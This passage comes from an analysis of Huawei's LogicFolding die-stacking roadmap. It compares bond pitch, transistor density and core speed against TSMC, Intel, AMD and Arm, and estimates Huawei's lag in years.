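| Intel Foveros Direct | 9 µm | 12,000 | – |

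TSMC calls its hybrid bonding SoIC, and Intel calls its own Foveros Direct. Huawei has 16 times as many joints per square millimetre as TSMC and 36 times as many as Intel. The article's summary mistakenly gives Huawei's lead over TSMC as 16 to 36 times.

TSMC has announced that stacked A14 dies will have 1.8 times as many connections per unit of area as stacked N2 dies. This supports the planned step from 6 to 4.5 µm, which would multiply the connections per unit of area by 1.78, although the announcement doesn't give either pitch. The 1.5 µm figure for Huawei comes from the company itself.

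Huawei leads TSMC and Intel in bond pitch, and the lead should grow, although Nenni was sceptical of its claims to be ahead of the whole world on a few measures. If Huawei reaches its planned pitch of 720 nm in 2029, it will have nearly 40 times as many joints per square millimetre as TSMC will have at 4.5 µm.

The lead partly reflects different needs. TSMC's customers can get more transistors from a finer process, so most of them have had little reason to split logic between dies. They can stack a compute die on a cache die, which takes far fewer connections than splitting logic does. Huawei has to get more out of stacking because its planar process is so far behind. If folding logic proves worthwhile, TSMC could apply it to much denser layers, though it would first have to develop joints as fine as Huawei's.

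### Will the gap narrow?

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called LogicFolding "certainly a breakthrough for Huawei" but not necessarily a threat to TSMC, according to All About Industries. He pointed out that Taiwan had been working on die stacking and hybrid bonding for many years. Huang has a stake in the comparison, since Nvidia competes with Huawei and relies on TSMC. His argument is sound for density, as AMD's processors show, but weaker for bonding, where Huawei has taken a known technique well beyond what TSMC offers.

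Futurum's *Does Huawei’s Tau Scaling Law Challenge the Logic Leadership* (2026) gives Huawei more credit, equating the first stacked chip's jump in density with about three years of conventional scaling. He Tingbo said in her keynote that Huawei's previous increase, from 126 to 155 MTr/mm², took three years. At that rate, about 7% a year, the jump from 155 to 238 would have taken Huawei about six years.

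However, adding a second tier gives a one-time gain in density. Huawei plans to increase density by about 5% a year from 2026 to 2030, more slowly than it did with planar chips. The Kirin 9050 Pro, at about 175 MTr/mm², is roughly three years behind the first Apple phone chip from TSMC's 3nm generation. Huawei's converted figure for 2030 is 215 MTr/mm², about the density of TSMC's N3P, which Apple's phone chips have used since 2025. On Huawei's roadmap, its lag in density would therefore grow from about three years now to five in 2030, then return to three with the jump planned for 2031.

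TechSoda is more optimistic and says Huawei is effectively bypassing EUV by shifting work from foundries to the design of whole systems. This describes the strategy fairly, but the article is optimistic partly because it misreads N+3's density. Ahmad and Wagner themselves conclude that "China is not closing the gap with Intel, Samsung and TSMC". Their reasons are that SMIC lacks EUV and backside power delivery and that its process is more complicated. They also argue that Chinese chips can matter strategically without matching TSMC's, if they are good enough for phones, networks and running AI models.

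The gap in AI processors is likely to widen at first. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times in 2026 to 9 times in 2028. It calls LogicFolding Huawei's long-term bet for overcoming its per-chip disadvantage, but the first Ascend processor to use it is not due until around 2030. He Tingbo herself made the modest claim that Huawei's solutions for phones and AI would be "competitive in the next ten years".

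### The lag in years

How far behind Huawei would be in 2031 depends on what "equivalent" means. The table assumes that Huawei meets its targets on time.

| Meaning of "equivalent" | What Huawei would match in 2031 | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Density per footprint, rivals planar | TSMC A14, 2028 | 3 years |
| Density per footprint, rivals stacked | AMD MI350X or MI450X, 2025–26 | 5–6 years |
| Density of each tier | TSMC processes from before 2023 | More than 8 years |
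| Speed of one core | Arm C1 Ultra, 2025 | About 6 years |

Quartz and other outlets implied a three-year lag by comparing Huawei's 2031 target with TSMC's 2028 target. The density estimates support that lag only if Huawei's stacked chips compete with planar ones. The lag would grow to seven years if Huawei needed until 2035, the end of the longer period in He's paper.

If stacking is counted for every company, AMD passes 295 MTr/mm² years before Huawei's 2031 target date. AMD's MI350X of 2025 combines N3P and N6 dies whose densities add up to about 325 MTr/mm². Reducing that sum by 23% for stacking would lower it to about 250, and the MI450X of 2026 would then be the first of the two chips to exceed 295.

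The lag behind TSMC is longest with a single tier of transistors. N+3 appeared in phones in 2025, about five years after TSMC began volume production of N6. If SMIC took two years for each further generation, the hypothetical N+4 would arrive in 2027, seven years after the TSMC process it would match. N+5 would follow in 2029 and still be less dense than the 3nm process that TSMC began mass-producing at the end of 2022. SMIC would then need three more density gains of about 20% each to come close to A14 in one tier, which would take until about 2035 at the same pace. Ahmad and Wagner doubt that shrinking transistors will remain attractive for that long.

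Speed is harder to predict because it depends on the core's design as well as the process. Ahmad and Wagner found that in whole-number calculations, Arm's C1 Ultra was twice as fast as the Kirin 9030 Pro's largest core, and the large core of Apple's M5 was 2.7 times as fast. Both date from 2025. Huawei's plan to go from 2.75 to 5 GHz would raise speed by a factor of 1.82. The Kirin 9050 Pro's core already does about 10% more work per cycle, and the two gains together would double the speed, matching the C1 Ultra. To match the M5, Huawei would have to increase the work per cycle by another 35% by 2031, or about 6% a year. That is possible, but Apple and Arm will have had six more years to improve their cores.
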